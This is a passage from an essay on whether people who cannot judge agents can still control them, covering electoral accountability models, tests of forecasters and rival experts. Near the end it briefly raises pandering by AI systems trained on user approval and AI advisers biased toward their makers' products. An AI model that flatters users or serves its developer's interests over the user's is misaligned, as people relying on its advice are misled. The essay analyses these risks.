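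Bagg sees three restraints on incumbents where elections are open and everyone can vote. Incumbents can't be sure of winning, so they hesitate to create powers that their opponents might inherit. The opposition is organised and can resist them. Some of the people around them, especially lawyers and journalists, sincerely believe in the rules. Only the third restraint depends on anyone's principles, and none requires voters to understand policies such as tariffs.

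This protection can remain even when the gap is zero. The official in the earlier example, who looks satisfactory six times out of ten whether good or bad, would survive five elections in a row only about 8 percent of the time.

Random removal also changes how long each person spends under bad agents. Suppose 100 principals have one agent each, and half the agents are bad. If nobody ever replaces an agent, 50 principals have a bad one for all five terms. If each principal instead has a 40 percent chance of drawing a new agent after each term, only about 20 have bad agents for all five terms. The number who have good agents throughout also falls from 50 to about 20, so the average quality stays the same. But this trade is worthwhile if the harm grows with time, as it does when a ruler uses each term to weaken the courts a little more. Popper also asked how to keep bad rulers from causing too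 much harm, and random removal is an answer that works even if voters can't recognise bad rulers.

However, voters who cannot judge may also be easy to please. Suppose an official controls the television news and looks satisfactory 95 percent of the time, whether good or bad. The gap is still zero, but the official survives five elections in a row about 77 percent of the time. Blind removal protects people because the incumbent can't control the result. Bagg makes this uncertainty a condition of his argument, and he accepts that elites have already captured many democracies to a substantial degree. If the same donors control both candidates, as Guerrero fears, the donors stay in power whichever candidate loses.

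### Would fixed terms or a lottery do as well?

If turnover is what matters, a vote may be unnecessary. A two-term limit removes every president on schedule, and flattering television coverage can't influence a lottery. In the pie example, strict turns kept the peace slightly better than a coin toss. Guerrero's randomly chosen legislators would also find it hard to entrench themselves if they had to leave office when their terms ended. Bagg supports randomly selected oversight bodies, though as an addition to elections.

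But a term limit removes a person and may leave the party in place. A retiring president can hand over to an ally, which leaves the losers no closer to taking office. Przeworski found that presidential democracies had an expected life of 21 years, compared with 72 for parliamentary ones. He thinks the most likely reason is that presidents rarely lose elections. Two out of three incumbents who ran again won, and most presidents left because of term limits. Presidential democracies differ from parliamentary ones in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that an incumbent losing an election helps a democracy last in a way that a term limit can't.

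Somebody also has to enforce a term limit. Bagg points to evidence that Xi Jinping used an anti-corruption campaign to replace opponents with allies before he moved to abolish China's presidential term limits in 2018. An opposition party that expects to win one day has a reason to defend the rules and the organisation to do it. Elections, unlike a lottery, give people a reason to build such parties. This is probably the best argument for voting that doesn't rely on voters' judgment, although it depends heavily on how strong the opposition is.

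Citizens of ancient Athens could vote to banish a man without trying him for anything. Popper notes that they did this purely as a precaution and did not regard him as guilty. The procedure was somewhere between a verdict and a blind removal. Voters still had to decide who was becoming too dangerous, which may be easier than deciding who governs well.

All these methods also remove people who should have stayed. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* objects that Popper's definition of democracy doesn't help when the rulers who lose power are the ones who believe in democracy. Popper held that no majority, however large, should be able to abolish the rule that lets people dismiss their government, but people still have to defend that rule after the election. Frequent removal is also disruptive, as politically motivated recalls were in Peru.

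### Patients, clients and users

The benefit Przeworski describes, avoiding violent conflict over power, mostly disappears outside politics. A patient's right to change doctors, for example, does not prevent violence, because neither side would have resorted to it anyway.

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason that carries over better. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere with their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. His standard example is a slave whose master is kind but could stop being kind at any time. A patient who can change doctors depends less on her doctor's goodwill than one who can't. She can leave a doctor who bullies her, and she doesn't need medical training to recognize bullying. But the right to change doctors doesn't protect her from agreeing to an operation that she doesn't know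 is unnecessary.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit held that citizens control their government only if their influence pushes it in a direction they can accept. People who vote at random influence who governs but give the government no direction. Pettit's theory therefore supports the right of removal, but blind use of that right would not meet his standard for control.

Private agents can also become hard to replace. An accountant who has kept a firm's books for twenty years may be the only person who understands them, and every further year makes leaving more expensive. A firm that changes accountants on a fixed schedule limits this dependence without judging the accountant's skill. Some banks similarly make employees in sensitive posts take two weeks off in a row, so that somebody else has to handle the accounts. But the firm pays for each new accountant to learn the books, and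 on average the new one is no better, so changing blindly is worth it only when the dependence would cost more than the changes.

Blind removal is worth even less when the replacement resembles the agent it replaces. Przeworski's losers accept the coin toss because it may put their own side in power, and random replacement shortens spells under bad agents only because the next agent may be different. A person who switches from one AI system to another may get a product built on the same underlying model, which gives the same bad advice. If the second product comes from a different company, the user can end the first company's hold on their money and future data without being able to judge either system, but the advice will be no better.

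## The reply that rough outcomes are enough

A principal can give an agent a reason to work by reacting to even one visible result, but not by removing agents blindly. Aristotle's householder doesn't have to understand roofing to stop hiring builders whose roofs leak. Economists have worked out how much control this gives a principal, mostly by studying voters who know only the outcomes.

### What voters can demand of an official

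*The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) starts with an easier case, in which voters can see what the official does. All voters want the same amount of public spending. The official wants more, because contractors who receive too much public money return some of it as campaign contributions, future jobs or business for the official's law firm. Voters set a spending limit and re-elect only an official who stays within it.

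The official has two options: take as much as possible this term and lose the election, or take only what the limit allows and stay. Let M be the most an official can take in a term, x the amount the limit allows, s the official's salary, w the pay in an ordinary job, and d the value today of a dollar received next term. Staying within the limit costs the official M − x now. Losing the election costs M + s − w next term, since an official with one term left will take M. Voters can therefore lower x until:

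M − x = d(M + s − w)

If M is $100,000, d is 0.8 and the salary equals outside pay, x is $20,000. Voters prevent four-fifths of the taking without removing anyone. If the salary is $10,000 higher, x falls to $12,000, which is one reason Barro thought voters might pay officials more than it takes to fill the post. The same limit holds in every term except the last, when the official has no later term to lose.

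Ferejohn (1986) pointed out in *Incumbent performance and electoral control* that that last term can make the whole arrangement fail. If voters know which term will be an official's last, they won't re-elect the official to it. The previous term then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Barro suggested that parties could reward good behaviour in a final term with later appointments. Ferejohn instead assumed there is no fixed last term.

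He also assumed that voters cannot see what the official does. In his model, the official first sees how favourable conditions are, measured by θ, which runs from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (ideal). Voters never see θ. The official then chooses how much effort to make, and voters see only the result, which is effort multiplied by θ. A result of 4 could come from 4 units of effort in ideal conditions or 8 units when θ is 0.5. Voters re-elect the official if the result reaches a target, K, so the official needs K/θ units of effort to stay. The official makes exactly that much effort if it seems worthwhile, and otherwise makes none and leaves office.

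For example, suppose keeping the job is worth 10 units of effort to the official and all values of θ are equally likely.

| Target | Official meets it when θ is at least | Chance of re-election | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 20% | 1.6 |

With a target of 2, an official in ideal conditions delivers only 2, though willing to deliver as much as 10. With a target of 8, the official gives up four times out of five. The middle target gets the most from the official, but half of all officials still lose their jobs. Since the officials in this model are identical, those who lose their jobs were unlucky in their conditions. Their successors will be no better, so voters remove them only to keep the threat of removal believable.

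This is a strong answer to the claim that people who cannot evaluate an agent cannot control one. Ferejohn's voters know nothing about policy or how a rival would have done. But they do know what the job is worth to the official and how much conditions vary, and they need both facts to choose a good target. Real voters could easily end up with a target of 2 or 8.

Voters' control over politicians also depends on a defeated party's chances of returning to office. If two parties alternate in power, the loser can expect to return soon, so it has less to fear from defeat and voters can demand less of it. Ferejohn concluded that voters do better with many parties, or by holding individual politicians responsible and never re-electing those they have voted out.

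Voters who want different things have a bigger problem, because they can end up bidding against each other. Suppose three districts each demand $10 million from an official who needs the support of two, so the official pays two and ignores the third. The third district would do better to ask for $9 million, so one of the others drops to $8 million, and the bidding continues until the official can stay in office while giving the districts almost nothing. Voters can avoid this by all judging the official on the same overall figure, such as national income. Ferejohn thought this might help explain why many people seem to vote on the state of the national economy rather than their own finances. In this case, voters have more control when they all use the same rough measure than when each knows accurately what they received.

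### Why the target should become easier

The table assumes that keeping the job is always worth 10. Ferejohn made a similar mistake when he worked out the best targets, and concluded that voters should set the same target every term. Gieczewski and Li (2024) corrected it in *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control*, a comment on his paper. A hard target next term makes re-election worth less, so the official has less reason to work for it now. Voters get more effort if they start with a hard target and then relax it.

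Gieczewski and Li solved the case where all conditions are equally likely, the cost of effort is proportional to effort, and defeated officials never return. The official meets the first target when θ is at least 0.5, the second when it is at least 0.379, and the third when it is at least 0.338, and the cutoff eventually falls toward 0.318. If a benefit next term is worth 90 percent of the same benefit now, their formulas give the targets below, measured in units of the value of holding office for one term.

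| Term | Target | Chance of re-election | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.59 | 50% | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.47 | 62% | 0.29 |
| Third | 0.42 | 66% | 0.28 |
| Much later | 0.40 | 68% | 0.27 |
| Every term, under Ferejohn's constant target | 0.52 | 50% | 0.26 |

The average result is better than Ferejohn's in every term, even when the target is lower, because officials work harder to keep a job that will get easier. Voters gain about 6 percent overall, mostly from avoiding a target that is too hard, since the best constant target would be only about 1 percent worse than the falling ones. The correction therefore matters more for what it implies about long careers than for how much voters gain.

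Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos (2021), in *Optimal Political Career Dynamics*, extended the idea by letting voters use an official's whole record. Under the best arrangement for voters, an official who fails in the first term loses the job. Later failures do less damage to an official with enough past successes, and a long enough run of successes brings permanent tenure, after which the official stops working. Voters accept this because the prospect of tenure made the official work hard earlier. The threat of removal may therefore have worked on a politician whom nobody can now remove. But this arrangement would be risky if Bagg is right that secure officials use their position to make themselves harder to remove.

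### Why voters may not carry out the threat

In Ferejohn's model, voters lose nothing by dismissing an official, because the replacement will be identical. If candidates differ, voters who consider only the future may keep an official they had threatened to dismiss. Fearon described this conflict between selection and sanctioning. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita note in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2014) that Fearon's argument applies whenever past results reveal even a little about future ones.

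Suppose a target of 5 would get the most effort from a mayor, and she finishes her term with a 4. Voters think a mayor who manages a 4 is probably a bit abler than a newcomer, so they keep her. She knew they would, so the target that matters to her is the result at which voters would think her no better than a newcomer, perhaps 3. Voters would get more work out of her if they could commit to dismissing anyone below 5, but on election day they have a good reason to make an exception. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita find that voters would almost always gain from voting at least somewhat irrationally. In this example, it would help them if the mayor believed they would hold a grudge over a 4.

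The conflict mostly disappears when a good official is one who works without being threatened. When officials differ in ability instead, it depends largely on how ability and effort combine. If able officials achieve more with the same effort, pushing everyone to work makes them stand out. If effort can make up for a lack of ability, a hard-working but mediocre official may look talented. Acharya and colleagues show that the conflict can return over a long career even in the first case. When able officials are rare, voters who have found one are reluctant to dismiss her for a bad term, because they may have to wait a long time for another.

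### Choosing agents who need little watching

Perhaps voters should rely less on the threat of removal. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, Mansbridge (2009) contrasts the usual sanctions model with one in which the agent already wants what the principal wants. Such an agent needs little monitoring, and accountability mostly means explaining and discussing decisions. She doesn't think the two models describe separate groups of people, since representatives' motives are always mixed.

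This idea is appealing for people who cannot judge an agent's work, but they still have to find such an agent. Promises help little, because an opportunist can make the same ones. Some useful signs don't take expertise to read. For example, a candidate who lives just behind the flood barrier has a personal reason to want it to hold. Voters can learn something about her motives on this issue from where she lives, but nothing about whether she can manage an engineering project.

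The alternative is trial and error: voters can try people and keep the ones who get good results. In the model by Kartik and colleagues, this is certain to succeed eventually only when the threat of removal is too weak to keep opportunists working in every term. Suppose each term ends in a pass or a fail. An official who works passes with probability p, and one who shirks passes with probability 1 − p, so the signal gap is 2p − 1. Let κ be the cost of effort as a share of the value of a term in office, and δ the weight the official gives next term relative to this one. Constant effort is possible only if:

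δ ≥ κ / (p − (1 − p)(1 − κ))

If effort costs 30 percent of the value of a term and p is 0.9, δ has to be at least 0.36, a level of patience most politicians probably have. If p is 0.6, δ has to be at least 0.94, and if p is below about 0.59, no amount of patience is enough.

When the condition holds, constant effort is possible but not guaranteed. Kartik and colleagues construct a bad pattern in which an official who has passed every term loses office after a single failure, even if the whole record still makes the official look better than a newcomer. Voters dismiss the official because they expect an opportunist with that record to shirk more than a newcomer would. The opportunist does shirk, because dismissal is coming anyway. Every official, even a good one, eventually loses office, and some newcomers shirk. Voters have the same right of removal and the same information in the good pattern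 and the bad one, and the patterns differ only in what voters and officials expect of each other.

When the condition fails, the opportunists' results eventually reveal them, while each good official has some chance of building a record so strong that voters always prefer them to a newcomer. A good official is guaranteed to stay eventually only if the pool contains some good officials, officials are easy to replace, and there are no retirements or term limits. If everyone is an opportunist, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone shirks. If good officials retire, voters have to search again.

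Suppose one official in ten is good, and half of the good ones lose office through early bad luck. On average, 19 officials would come and go before a good one stayed. If each served a single four-year term, the search would take 76 years. That is somewhat reassuring for a long-lived institution, but of little help to someone choosing a surgeon.

### Estimates from American governors

Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, estimated how much discipline and selection achieve in practice. They used data on 93 governors from US states with a two-term limit, nearly all of whom served between 1978 and 2014. In their model, good governors always work hard, and bad ones do so only if they benefit from it. Voters see how well a governor performs but not how hard the governor works. Aruoba and colleagues measured performance by the share of poll respondents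 who rated the governor excellent or good.

They estimate that 52 percent of governors are good. Hard work raises a governor's chance of re-election by 27 percentage points, from 45 to 72 percent. They assume that the burden of hard work varies evenly among bad governors, from nothing to the whole value of a term in office, so the better chance of re-election gives 27 percent of bad governors a reason to work hard. This brings the share of all governors who work hard in their first term to 65 percent, compared with 52 percent if nobody could run again.

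The estimated effect on selection is smaller. Good governors win re-election 72 percent of the time and bad ones about 52 percent, so 60 percent of second-term governors are good. Discipline also weakens selection, because bad governors who work hard in their first term look like good ones, and then stop working once they have won their second. Altogether, the chance of a second term makes voters 4.2 percent better off than under a one-term limit. About two-thirds of this gain comes from discipline.

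Rough outcomes give voters some control, though nearly three-quarters of bad governors still don't work hard. Even if voters could see exactly how hard governors worked, only 42 percent of bad ones would work hard and voters would be just 0.5 percent better off, because elections also depend heavily on things unrelated to performance. If those other influences disappeared too, the gain would be 4.8 percent.

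The comparison with a one-term limit comes from the model because most of these states had no such limit. As a check, Aruoba and colleagues looked at 30 governors who could serve only one term. The governors' average rating was 55.3 percent, close to the model's prediction of 54.0 percent.

A more serious problem is that approval ratings measure whether voters are pleased, and a governor can please people without serving them well. The ratings do reflect some real results. For example, they are about three points lower for each additional point of unemployment. The estimates also hold up without election-year polls, which are taken when governors have the most reason to court popularity. But Aruoba and colleagues accept that if governors pander to voters, higher ratings may not mean that voters are better off.

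### Results that come late or go unmeasured

Voters in Ferejohn's model see the full result before they vote, but real voters often don't. The signal gap can then be negative, as with the gas tax. A mayor who skips maintenance on the flood barrier can spend the money on roads, and if the barrier fails eight years later, voters may punish a successor who inherited the problem. Longer terms would let more of the results appear before the vote, but would also keep bad mayors in office longer.

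Other results never become visible. In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied agents who have several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. One of their examples is teachers whose pay depends on test scores. If test preparation takes time away from teaching curiosity or clear writing, a stronger reward for test scores makes the rest of the teaching worse. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that paying a fixed wage can be better than rewarding only the part of the job that is easy to measure.

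The same applies to the threat of removal. Suppose a mayor would normally divide ten hours a week equally between fixing potholes and inspecting the flood barrier. If voters judge her only by the potholes and set a high target, she might spend nine hours on potholes and one on inspections. Voters would see better roads and conclude that their target was working. They might be better off with an easier target, or with none. The problem is smaller when one task helps with another, as when road crews also notice blocked drains.

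Pandering exploits what principals can see more directly. An official who panders does what looks right to voters despite having reason to think it is wrong. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts showed in 2001 that this can happen even when voters are reasonable. Pandering is also a worry with AI systems trained on users' approval.

Suppose the more popular of two policies is the right one 70 percent of the time. An official who always knows which policy is right will choose the popular one 70 percent of the time. A less able official who follows advice that is right 80 percent of the time will choose it only 62 percent of the time. Voters who see only the choice are therefore right to treat choosing the popular policy as a small sign of ability. When the less able official's advice favours the unpopular policy, that policy has a 63 percent chance of being right. But choosing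 it would make the official look less able, so an official who badly wants to stay in office may choose the popular one.

If voters will find out before the election whether the policy worked, the official has a reason to follow the advice instead of pandering. Pandering is also pointless for officials who are certain to win or lose. Canes-Wrone and colleagues therefore expected it mainly when the race is close and voters won't see the results before the election.

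In *The Politician and the Judge*, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (2004) asked when voters are better off with an official they cannot remove. They compared decisions made by referendum, by an elected politician and by a "judge" who never faces re-election. The judge has no reason to pander, but voters cannot remove one whose aims they dislike. They found that the judge is most useful when the public knows little about which decision is right and is slow to learn how it turned out. On such decisions, the right of removal can leave voters worse off than having no such right, because it gives an official who knows the right decision a reason to make the wrong one. This supports taking some technical decisions away from elected officials, but not giving up elections in general.

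### When better-informed voters do worse

Pandering harms voters because a bad decision can help an official win. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita show that better information can harm voters even when bad decisions never help an official win. In their main model, an incumbent is either a moderate, who always chooses the policy voters want, or an extremist, who prefers a different one. After one term, voters either keep the incumbent or elect a challenger, who may also be an extremist. Informed voters see the policy, while uninformed voters see only how well off they are, which depends partly on luck.

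When voters are informed, any departure from what they want reveals an extremist and loses the election, so a small compromise is pointless. The extremist copies a moderate completely if δ, the weight on the second term, is at least 1/(5 − 3p), where p is the share of moderates, and otherwise doesn't compromise at all. When voters are uninformed, a small compromise slightly improves the chance of re-election, so the extremist compromises partially.

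Information therefore has opposite effects depending on how much the extremist wants to stay in office. If that desire is weak, informed voters get an extreme policy in the first term but can then remove the extremist. Uninformed voters get a milder policy but sometimes keep the extremist. If the desire is strong, informed voters get exactly the policy they want in the first term but learn nothing about whom they have elected. Uninformed voters get a somewhat worse policy and learn a little.

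The table applies the article's formulas to a case where half of politicians are moderates. In that case, extremists copy moderates when δ is at least 0.29. The extremists' preferred policy is 0.84 away from the voters', on a scale where luck has a standard deviation of 1. The losses are relative to having a moderate in office for both terms.

| Weight on the second term (δ) | Loss to informed voters | Loss to uninformed voters |
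|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.309 | 0.255 |
| 0.50 | 0.176 | 0.229 |
| 0.90 | 0.3175 | 0.3173 |

Informed voters do clearly worse in the first row, where the present matters most and extremists have little reason to copy moderates. They do better in the second row. In the third, almost everything depends on the second term, and uninformed voters have a tiny advantage because they are slightly better at telling the politicians apart. The extremists also have to be fairly extreme for ignorance to help much. If the extremists' preferred policy were only 0.4 from the voters', informed voters would do better even with a weight of 0.25.

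Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita also consider officials who differ in ability and choose how hard to work. If voters see only the result, officials can seem more able by working harder, which gives them a reason to do so. If voters can also see the effort, they allow for it when they judge ability, and that reason disappears. When effort achieves at least as much for able officials as for less able ones, voters are always better off not seeing it, because officials work harder and voters choose between them at least as well. When effort makes up for a lack of ability, officials still work harder if voters can't see their effort, but voters become worse at choosing between them.

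## The reply that rival agents reveal each other's quality

The voters in Ferejohn's model judge one official at a time, by results alone. Most real agents have rivals who want the job and know something about the work. An opposition party can point out that a flood barrier cost too much, and a second mechanic can tell a customer that her engine only needs adjusting. If rivals expose each other's failings, a principal might be able to pick the better one without understanding the work. Economists have studied this possibility mostly by looking at forecasters, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened.

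### Why one expert is hard to test

Suppose a forecaster announces the chance of rain every day. An obvious check is calibration, which requires that it rain on about 40 percent of the days when the forecast was 40 percent, and likewise for every other forecast. Someone who knows the true chances will pass in the long run. But passing doesn't take much knowledge. In a place where it rains on half of all days, someone who says "50 percent" every morning will also pass.

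That person at least knows the climate, but Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster doesn't need to. By choosing forecasts partly at random, anyone can be practically certain of ending up calibrated, whatever the weather does. In a version that Foster published a year later, the forecaster only has to look at her own record. Suppose it has rained too often on the days when she said 40 percent, and not often enough on the days when she said 50 percent. She picks one of the two forecasts at random for tomorrow, with odds that depend on the sizes of the two errors. Rain would tend to worsen the first error and reduce the second, and a dry day would do the opposite, so on average the errors stay under control.

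Like calibration, many other tests of forecasters can be fooled. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) restates a 2003 result by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that use only the forecasts and outcomes from a limited number of days. If a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass such a test, a completely uninformed one can also make passing likely, regardless of what happens.

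The proof models forecasting as a contest between an ignorant forecaster and nature, which tries to make the forecaster fail. If nature had to reveal its plan first, including any coin tosses it would use, the forecaster could announce that plan as the forecast and would probably pass, because the test rarely rejects correct forecasts. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that moving second gives no advantage in such a contest if both sides can randomise, so the forecaster has a random strategy that works just as well without seeing nature's plan. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, extended the result to many tests with no fixed end date.

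Under such a test, the signal gap can be close to zero however long the record is. If an informed expert passes 95 percent of the time, so can an ignorant one. Penalties don't help either. Suppose a client pays an expert a fee worth 10 and imposes a penalty worth 100 if the test rejects the forecasts. With a 5 percent chance of rejection, both experts expect to gain 10 − 5 = 5, so both accept the contract.

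Some tests avoid these results, but they need more information or stronger assumptions. In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni require the expert to state a complete theory in advance, including what it would predict after events that turn out not to happen. Their basic test also needs an endless record. Other tests rely on assumptions about how the world works. If everyone knows that each day's rain is like a toss of the same biased coin, the tester can ask for a single probability and compare it with the long-run frequency. Sandroni and Shmaya found a test for a wider class of processes, in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability. It works with endless data, but the impossibility result holds again for any fixed amount of data.

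A tester can also ask the expert to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction, as in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010). This works for processes whose regularities anyone could eventually learn from data. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (2009), Stewart gives the tester initial beliefs about which processes are likely. His test usually separates informed from uninformed experts, but it rejects an informed expert when the tester would quickly have learned the truth without help.

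This is little comfort to a voter who has only a four-year record to judge and no theory of the economy. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* proves that when experts may propose any theory, no test that passes the true theory is guaranteed to discredit a strategic expert by a given date. But the ignorant expert in these theorems has to know the test and work out how to beat it, and Sandroni and Shmaya note that the proofs show a winning scheme exists without explaining how to construct it. The theorems therefore show that a good record need not mean much, but not that charlatans usually have good records.

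### Why a second expert helps

Suppose there are two kinds of day, equally common and in no particular order. On one kind the chance of rain is 80 percent, and on the other it is 20 percent. Anna can tell them apart and forecasts accordingly. Ben can't, so he always says 50 percent. Both are calibrated, so each would pass a calibration test if tested alone.

A likelihood ratio separates them quickly. Each day, the tester divides the probability Anna gave to what happened by the probability Ben gave to it, then multiplies the running total by the result. That daily result is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when the likelier outcome happens and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when it doesn't. If the likelier outcome happens on eight days out of ten, the ratio after ten days is 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 6.9. After fifty days at the same rate, it is about 15,000. The tester needs only both sets of forecasts and a record of when it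 rained, and doesn't have to know any meteorology.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, explain why a second expert helps a tester judge the first. A lone tester who can't tell the two kinds of day apart sees a single process with a 50 percent chance of rain, and so can never find Ben's forecast wrong. Once someone who can tell them apart is also forecasting, the tester can see that Ben's forecast is worse. In their test, either the informed expert wins or the other expert's forecasts were close to the informed ones, in which case the choice between them matters less.

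Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, use disagreement differently. They look at the periods in which one expert put the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40 percent and another put it at 30 percent. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40 and 30 percent of those periods, so if the disagreement recurs often enough, at least one expert must fail. An expert who knows the true chances always passes in the long run. A false expert facing a true one fails in all but a small set of possible worlds, although "small" is a technical term from topology here and doesn't mean improbable.

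These comparisons work only if the rivals keep disagreeing. If Anna and Ben disagree for a week and then make identical forecasts forever, later data can't show who was right about that week. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, therefore allow their test to be undecided. They prove that any test that never ranks the wrong expert above one who knows the truth must sometimes be undecided.

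A more basic objection is that both experts may be ignorant. Sandroni and Olszewski argue in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (2009) that experts can manipulate comparisons too. Feinberg and Stewart's own results show how important it is that at least one expert is informed. To stop two false experts from both passing, Feinberg and Stewart need a stricter test that also fails some true experts.

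How much this matters depends on what the principal wants to know. A patient with two bad doctors can use a ranking to choose between them, but she can't learn from it that she should look for a third. If only one candidate in twenty is good, as in the earlier example of capture, two candidates chosen at random will include a good one less than 10 percent of the time.

### When nobody tries the rival's advice

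Officials and doctors mostly make decisions, which are harder to compare than forecasts. If a government rejects a new railway that the opposition wanted, nobody finds out how well the railway would have worked. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether voters could still tell which side is better informed.

In his model, a government chooses one of several options in each period, and an opposition recommends one. One side knows everything the other knows, and more. Voters see what both sides pick, but they see the result of only the government's choice. The model assumes that all voters want the same things and that results appear immediately, so it leaves out two difficulties that real voters face.

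Suppose both sides honestly choose what they think is best. Babichenko gives an example with a safe option always worth 2 and a risky one worth either 1 or 3. The government and the opposition make each of the following pairs of choices in a third of all periods.

| Government chooses | Opposition advises | Chance that the risky option succeeds, if the opposition knows more | The same chance, if the government knows more |
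|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0% | 40% |
| Safe | Risky | 80% | 40% |
| Risky | Risky | 80% | 80% |

In the second row, the government passes up a very good project if the opposition knows more, and avoids a bad one if the government knows more. But voters see the risky option's result only in the third row, where it succeeds 80 percent of the time in either case. Because the record is the same in both cases, voters can't learn from it which side knows more, however long it gets.

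Voters can do better when both sides care only about winning. Babichenko considers scoring tests, which give each period a number and choose the government if the average is above zero and the opposition if it is below. If the average is exactly zero, the test chooses a side named in advance. He finds a scoring test that always identifies the better informed side in the long run when the two sides choose simultaneously. With two options, the score is the value of the result if both sides chose the same option, and minus that value if they chose differently. The government therefore wants to match the opposition's choice, and the opposition wants to avoid a match. An average of zero goes to the government.

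For example, suppose one option is worth 3 and the other 1, each is equally likely to be the better one, and only the opposition knows which it is. The government can do no better than pick at random, and the opposition recommends the worse option every time. In half of the periods, the government picks the better option, so the two sides differ and the score is −3. In the other half, both pick the worse option and the score is +1. The average is −1, so the opposition wins. If the government also knows which option is better, it can choose that option a quarter of the time and the worse one otherwise. The average is then zero whatever the opposition recommends, so the government wins the tie.

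This test identifies the right side, but it encourages bad government. If both sides know which option is better, the government can avoid losing only by choosing it a quarter of the time. The public then gets an average of 1.5, when it would get 2 if the government tossed a coin and 3 if it always chose the better option. If the options were worth 10 and 1, the government would choose the better one only once in eleven periods.

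Babichenko proves that no scoring test can avoid this problem. With two options, no test can both identify the better informed side and guarantee the public more than half the welfare it could have had. A test can identify the side that wins ties as better informed only if that side behaves differently depending on which option is better. If one choice were clearly the best way to win the test, it would usually still be the best after a slight change in beliefs, even one that made the other option better for the public. The side would then make the same choice in both cases, which would reveal nothing. So the test has to leave each side unsure what the other will do, and a government that keeps its rival unsure will often choose the worse option on purpose.

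An opposition usually responds to what a government has already decided. In that case, no scoring test works in general, even if voters don't mind bad decisions. This is partly because, under any test that might have worked, the opposition can tie without knowing anything. Ties therefore can't go to the opposition, and for a further reason they can't go to the government either.

The special case of one safe and one risky option shows how much the order of speaking matters. Suppose the opposition speaks first. If the government takes the safe option, the score is zero. If it takes the risky one, the score measures how much worse the opposition's advice was than the alternative, and the opposition wins ties. A better informed opposition can protect itself by always giving its best advice, while a better informed government can win by choosing the risky option whenever it knows the opposition's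 advice is wrong. That includes going ahead with a project that the opposition supported and the government knows will fail, so here too the government shows its knowledge partly by making bad decisions.

If the government moves first, no scoring test works even in this special case. An opposition that knows the government was wrong to play safe can't prove it, because nobody will see how the risky option would have turned out. Babichenko also shows that an ignorant opposition can imitate a knowledgeable one. Suppose a quarter of the projects that the government rejects would have succeeded. An opposition that knows which ones can complain about exactly those, but an opposition that knows nothing can complain about a random quarter of the rejected projects and its record will look the same. As long as the government makes the best decisions it can, no reasonable kind of test, scoring or otherwise,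 can identify the better informed side in every such case.

These results weaken the idea that a loud opposition is enough to inform voters. But they depend on the extreme assumption that politicians care only about passing the test, and on limits to what the two sides can say. Babichenko describes several changes that make it possible again to identify the better informed side. When the sides choose simultaneously, voters could run the test in only a small and shrinking share of periods and reward good results in the rest. This almost always identifies the better informed side with little loss of welfare, though it is hard to imagine an electorate doing it.

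It is more practical to make both sides predict the consequences of what the government actually does, because voters can then compare the predictions with the result. Suppose a government says its new port will create 10,000 jobs, the opposition says 2,000, and the port creates 3,000. The opposition was off by 1,000 and the government by 7,000. Over many decisions, the better informed side will have the smaller average squared error. Voters can judge the port forecasts from the job figures without having a view on ports. Babichenko remarks that astute politicians often prefer to talk about what untried policies would have done.

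The other practical change is to let both sides govern. Voters can then compare their results and keep the side that does better, which also gives each side a reason to govern well. This adds to Przeworski's case for alternation, because even when voters remove a government without being able to evaluate it, they gain experience of the alternative. In practice the comparison is rougher than in the model, because governments inherit different conditions, as Britain's did in 2010, and there are few changes of government to average over.

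### AI systems with different biases

Competition might also improve what agents do before anybody compares their records. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a person who consults AI systems from several companies whose aims all differ somewhat from hers. They show that if the companies' biases offset each other, she can do almost as well as she would with a system that fully shares her aims.

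The condition is that some weighted average of the companies' aims comes close to the user's. Let u be how good an outcome is for the user, Uᵢ how good it is for company i, and wᵢ a set of weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For some constant c, and for every action and every state of the world, the condition is:

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the convex hull of the companies' aims. The user's aims have to lie within ε of this set, apart from a constant, but no single company's aims have to be close to hers.

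Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who uses AI systems made by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get well but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose there are three companies, A, B and C, and each values a sale of its own drug at 0.3 on top of the patient's benefit. Whichever drug the doctor prescribes, exactly one company gets the extra 0.3, so the average of the three companies' aims is the patient's benefit plus 0.1. The constant cancels the 0.1, so ε is zero.

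In the version that matters most for a right of replacement, each company sets how its system will behave, and the doctor evaluates all the systems and contracts with the best one. Suppose each of the three drugs is best for a third of patients. The right drug is worth 0.6 to a patient and a wrong one 0.4. The table compares a system that always recommends A's drug with one that recommends the right drug for each patient.

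| System the doctor uses | Average benefit to patients | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends A's drug | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
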